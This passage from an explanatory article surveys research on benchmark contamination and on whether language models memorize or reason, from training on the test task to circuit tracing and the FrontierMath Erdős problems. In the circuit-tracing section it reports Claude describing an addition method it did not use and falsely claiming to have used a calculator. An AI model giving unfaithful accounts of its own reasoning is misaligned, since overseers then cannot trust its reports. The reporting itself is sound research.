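In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study this kind of practice, which they call training on the test task. A developer uses knowledge of what a benchmark tests when preparing a model, for example by adding exercises in a question-and-answer format or choosing the mix of web pages that gives the best benchmark scores. No test question needs to leak, and the researchers don't consider the practice improper. But it can make one model look more capable than another that has had less of this preparation.

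They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. To allow for differences in computing, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy, C is the compute used for pretraining, and r is the score from guessing. c is the point where models start to do better than guessing, and α is how quickly they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at the same level of compute. ε is random variation.

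They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and calculated θ again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The table gives the newer models' lead in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Before the extra practice | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |

The remaining leads weren't statistically significant. Older models improved much more from the same training, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on something similar.

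To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately gave copies of the older models an advantage by fine-tuning them on the practice material. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers trained both groups further on practice material, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

They also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. In the usual format, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, newer models did not clearly outperform older ones. When the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models did much better than older ones. Newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests, since memorizing particular questions would be less likely to help in only one format.

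This method gives a fairer comparison, but it doesn't prove that practice caused the entire original gap. Newer models might have learned mathematics more effectively from better general text, and extensive practice could have brought the older models up to the same level. The method also requires access to the weights, and to estimate each model's training compute, the researchers needed to know how many tokens it had trained on.

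### Estimating the mix of training text

A base model that starts writing without a prompt tends to produce the kinds of text it trained on. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, used this tendency to estimate what was in the training data of open-weight models. They had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts, given only a start-of-text marker, and used another language model to sort the texts into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing.

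For models with known training data, the estimated and actual shares of web text had a correlation of 0.916. Estimates of stylistic features, such as sentence length, were less closely related to the real data. A high correlation doesn't mean that the percentages are accurate, because the correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were half the true share.

These estimates can help explain broad differences between models. For example, models that generated more question words tended to do better on ARC Challenge, perhaps because they had trained on more question-and-answer text. But a few thousand samples reveal almost nothing about a single page in a corpus of billions of pages, so they can't show whether the train problem was in a model's training data. The method also works less well for chat models, because post-training changes what they generate.

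### What researchers still can't find out

None of these tests identifies the source documents or shows how many times a problem occurred in the corpus. If a model is given "A train covers 120" and completes the train problem, the text may have come from one page or ten thousand, and those pages may have included the right answer, a wrong answer or no answer.

Indirect tests can therefore cast doubt on a benchmark score, but they can't show whether match counts predict the model's answers or which documents helped it.

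## What a match says about how the model reaches an answer

Retraining can show that a model learned to solve the train problem from the cyclist problem, which is the ability's provenance. It doesn't reveal the mechanism, the steps the network takes to get from the question to "80 km/h".

### One set of training sums, three ways to add

There are 90 two-digit numbers, so there are 8,100 ways to add one to another. Imagine a corpus that contains only the 4,455 sums whose last digits add up to 9 or less, such as 12 + 34. None of them requires carrying a 1. Three different programs could reproduce this corpus perfectly:

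- a lookup table, which stores every sum in the corpus with its answer;
- a column adder, which adds the last digits and the first digits separately but never carries;
- a full adder, which also carries.

| Program | 12 + 34 | 36 + 59 | The 4,455 seen sums | The 3,645 new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 46 | No entry | 100% | Can only guess |
| Column adder | 46 | 85 | 100% | 0% |
| Full adder | 46 | 95 | 100% | 100% |

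A search of the corpus finds the same matches whichever of the three programs the model has learned, and all three score perfectly on the seen sums. Only a test on the new sums can distinguish the full adder from the other two.

Even then, a correlation between matches and correct answers could mislead a researcher. The lookup table and the column adder both succeed on sums with a match and fail on sums without one. Someone who took this as proof of memorization would be wrong about the column adder, which has learned an incomplete rule and doesn't store any two-digit sums.

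A model can also use both memory and calculation to reach an answer. Many people learn the sums of single digits by heart at school, then use them with a rule for carrying to add larger numbers. If a model does the same, the question of whether it memorized or calculated the answer to 36 + 59 has no single correct answer.

### How much provenance explains

Knowing where an ability came from is still useful. A match can disprove the claim that a problem was new to the model, as the copied ZebraLogic puzzles did for Olmo 3. Match counts can also predict failures. GPT-J did much worse on multiplication with rarer numbers, and nanochat rarely answered factual questions that its corpus didn't cover. By retraining models, researchers can identify the kind of material that taught a skill, including texts that show a procedure without giving the answer.

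Someone choosing a model may care less about the mechanism than about whether a good benchmark score will carry over to their own problems. To find out, they need to test the model on problems it hasn't seen, and the training data is the best evidence of which problems those are.

The main objection is that a match doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The Pythia models all trained on the Pile, so the matches in the corpus were the same for all of them. Yet the smallest models answered trivia questions at about chance level while larger ones did better, so the matches alone can't explain the difference.

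A second objection is that if even a page that teaches the method counts as a match, almost every correct answer has one, and so do many wrong answers. Wang and colleagues made the opposite mistake for GSM8K when they treated a missing correlation as evidence of reasoning.

Researchers can largely answer the second objection by defining a match before they look at the model's answers. The GPT-J test could have failed, because the model could have done equally well with common and rare numbers. No search, however good, can answer the first objection. Researchers would need to test the model on altered problems or examine the network's internals.

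### Memorizing puzzles while learning to solve them

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used altered problems to study whether a model can memorize its training puzzles and also learn to solve new ones. They chose Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

Suppose Anna says, "I am a knave and Ben is a knave", and Ben says, "Anna is a knave". Anna can't be a knight, because a knight wouldn't claim to be a knave. So she is a knave and her statement is false, which means Ben is a knight. Now change Anna's "and" to "or". If she were a knave, her statement would be true, which is impossible. So Anna is the knight and Ben is the knave. Changing one word reverses both answers, and a model that recalls the original solution will get the new puzzle wrong.

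A program can generate, solve and alter such puzzles. There are about 10²⁴ different puzzles with eight people, so a model can't memorize more than a tiny fraction. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini separately on each puzzle size, usually with 1,000 training puzzles. They trained some versions on worked steps and others on only the questions and final answers.

The researchers measured memorization with this score:

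memorization score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change).

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after a change, the share it still solves is 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. This means the model solved 36 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

GPT-4o mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles. Memorization scores on the training set were around 0.5 for puzzles with eight people. Changing the logic caused more failures than changing names or the order of the statements. The models failed almost completely when the puzzle reversed the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth.

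The models nevertheless got better at puzzles that were not in their training data. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing all eight identities at random would succeed once in 256 attempts. Llama, trained the same way and only on eight-person puzzles, solved 87% of three-person puzzles.

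As training went on, Llama's memorization score rose, but it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. In a hypothetical example, an early model solves 40 of 100 puzzles and fails 24 of those (60%) after a change, while a later model solves all 100 and fails 40 (40%). The score rises from 0.24 to 0.40, even though the later model's solutions are more reliable.

The score can also be above zero without any memorization. A model that reasons through every puzzle but makes a mistake 30% of the time would score about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on unseen ones, which is stronger evidence of memorization because ordinary mistakes should affect both.

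In another experiment, every training answer had at least one person's identity wrong. Llama still improved on new puzzles, and this improvement can't have come from recalling correct solutions. It may have learned from the identities that were still right, or partly from the answer format. GPT-4o mini didn't improve when all the training answers were wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

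These results show that recall and a more general skill can develop from the same examples, but they don't show what that skill is. The project's web page, *How to Measure Memorization in Reasoning Tasks*, leaves open whether the models learned shortcut rules that work only on some puzzles. Such a rule would resemble the column adder, which adds correctly except when a sum needs carrying.

Newer models are much better at solving the puzzles. In the original comparison, the best ordinary models without fine-tuning solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person puzzles. A revised version of the paper reports that OpenAI's o1, which writes a long chain of thought, solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles.

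### Tracing an addition inside Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers build a "replacement model" by replacing parts of the original network with more interpretable components. These components contain features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then trace which features activate others to produce the answer.

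For 36 + 59, the trace showed two calculations running in parallel:

1. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a sum of about 92.
2. The other worked out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a sum ending in 5.

Claude combined "about 92" and "ends in 5" to get 95. It had memorized the last digit of the sum for each pair of last digits, but it used this small table within a calculation that also worked for other numbers. It wasn't simply retrieving a stored answer to 36 + 59, nor was it using the method taught in school.

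When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The trace contained no such steps. A model can learn to explain addition from texts that explain it, while learning to add in a different way.

A written chain of thought can be just as misleading. In another test, Claude had to find the cosine of 23423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The trace suggested that it was guessing. For the square root of 0.64, however, the trace showed Claude using the square root of 64, as it had written.

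The same last-digit feature was also active in texts that didn't look like arithmetic. In one, a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, the model had to predict the year. Each volume's year is its number plus 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 + 9" with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The last digit changed as expected, which is evidence that the feature helped produce the answer.

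A researcher who searched the training data for "36 + 59" would not find that citation. If Claude learned some of its addition from tables and reference lists, even a search for other sums would miss part of the skill's source. The trace can't show whether it did, because it describes what the network does with the digits, not which documents it learned this from. Nobody outside Anthropic can search the training data to find out.

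Circuit tracing has limits too. The replacement model only approximates the original, and the traces leave out much of how attention determines which parts of the text to combine. Researchers also have to interpret each trace individually. A clear result for a two-digit sum doesn't mean they could explain a ten-page solution to a competition problem.

### A direction for reasoning and a direction for recall

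In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general internal sign of whether a model is reasoning or recalling. They studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four open-weight families, including Olmo 2.

As a network processes a token, each layer adds to a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that later layers read. The researchers recorded these numbers at the end of each question, just before the model began to answer. They then calculated

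direction = average for reasoning questions − average for memory questions.

GPT-4o scored questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by how much reasoning they seemed to need. Questions with higher scores tended to lie further along the direction. In Llama 3 8B, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84. The direction also separated mathematics problems from factual questions in more than one language.

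To test whether the direction affects the model's answers, Hong and colleagues shifted the model's activity along it as the model answered. Shifting towards reasoning raised Llama's score on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%, but Olmo 2's only from 11.5% to 12.3%. Gains on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions ranged from 0.9 points for Mistral to 15.5 for Gemma 2. The researchers chose the strength of the shift separately on validation questions.

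Hong and colleagues also tested the models on GSM-Symbolic, which takes problems from GSM8K and changes details such as the numbers. Moving the models away from reasoning lowered their GSM-Symbolic scores more than their GSM8K scores, and a small shift slightly raised their GSM8K scores. They suggest that GSM8K had leaked into the training data and that the models were partly recalling it.

The weakened model may have memorized the original problems, but the scores don't establish this. It may fail more of the altered problems simply because new numbers can make a problem harder. For Olmo 2, researchers could check for memorization by searching its public training data and comparing its results on questions with and without matches.

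It's also unclear what the direction represents. The researchers took their measurements before the model began its answer, so the direction may show what kind of question the model has recognized more than how it will solve it. A model could recognize the train problem as a calculation and still recall "80 km/h" instead of calculating it.

Hong and colleagues define memorization as failing when a problem changes. They acknowledge that other researchers define it by the effect of removing a similar example from the training data, and that the two may involve different mechanisms. In the addition example, the column adder would count as memorizing under the first definition because it fails on sums that require carrying, but it might not under the second, because removing any one sum from its training data probably wouldn't change its answers. The study covers only fairly small models and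 mostly short answers, so its findings may not apply to models that write long chains of thought.

### Can internal signals predict a fragile solution?

Researchers who understand how a model solved a problem should be able to predict whether it would solve a slightly different one. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, July 2026) turns this kind of prediction into a competition. Participants get a mathematics problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They must predict whether the model will still give correct answers after the change.

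The organizers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. One used the network's internal state at the end of the problem and predicted correctly 58% of the time. The other used signs of the model's confidence while it wrote its chain of thought and was correct 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Results varied by about 8 and 10 points, respectively, between parts of the small validation set, so the first method is barely distinguishable from guessing.

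Štefánik and colleagues also plan a method that estimates how much the model relied on memorized training examples. This would test one of the main claims for matching, which is that matches show which solutions depend on memory. If they do, they should help predict which solutions will fail when the problem changes. The organizers had not yet built this method when they published the results for the other two methods.

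Xie and colleagues had similarly limited success using Llama's internal states to tell which three-person training puzzles it could still solve after a change. Given one puzzle it could still solve and one it couldn't, their best classifier would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 63% for a classifier that used only text. Internal signals add information, but not enough to say with confidence whether a particular answer came from recall.

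### Problems with no published answer

If nobody has solved a mathematical problem, a model can't have memorized the solution. But a problem may be listed as unsolved only because the people keeping the list don't know about the solution.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. Finding those papers was enough to reject the claim of a new discovery, even without knowing how GPT-5 had found them.

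Bloom later helped create a more careful test with Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and mathematicians had already studied most of them closely, so an overlooked solution is less likely than for the more obscure problems on his website.

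The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and no internet access. In the first results, published in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Across additional attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved five.

One of the five concerns the prime numbers that divide sums. For example, adding the members of the set 1, 2, 3 in pairs gives 3, 4 and 5, which are divisible by the primes 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that for a set of n numbers, the number of such primes grows at least as fast as log n. Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n, which is much larger than log n for large sets.

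No text known at the time contained this proof, so the model can't simply have recited it, but the proof could combine methods from many published papers. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes contamination by earlier literature as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a model reproduces a published solution. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known techniques in a way that would count as real research if a person did it. They say it can be hard to judge where a particular solution falls.

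Astra solved the problem about primes in all four attempts, apparently with three different arguments. The weakest proved growth of at least n^(1/8) and the strongest at least n^(1/2). The variety makes it less likely that the model was following one unpublished proof in its training data. But all three use elementary methods, which are common in the literature. The researchers also stress that their comparison of the proofs is preliminary.

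Tracing the sources of those methods would be difficult even with Astra's training data, which OpenAI hasn't released. The model also had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so it could have found a technique there during an attempt. Access to the same library made no difference to accuracy in an earlier benchmark, but that doesn't show whether Astra used the library for these proofs.

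A failure on this test is even harder to interpret, because the model may find an argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a result that the paper could cite.

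The problems also lose their value as a test once people publish the solutions. The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. All of these solutions appeared after June 2026, and no model that Epoch AI had tested by October 29 had a published knowledge cutoff later than that June. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends, but each new solution makes the remaining set smaller.
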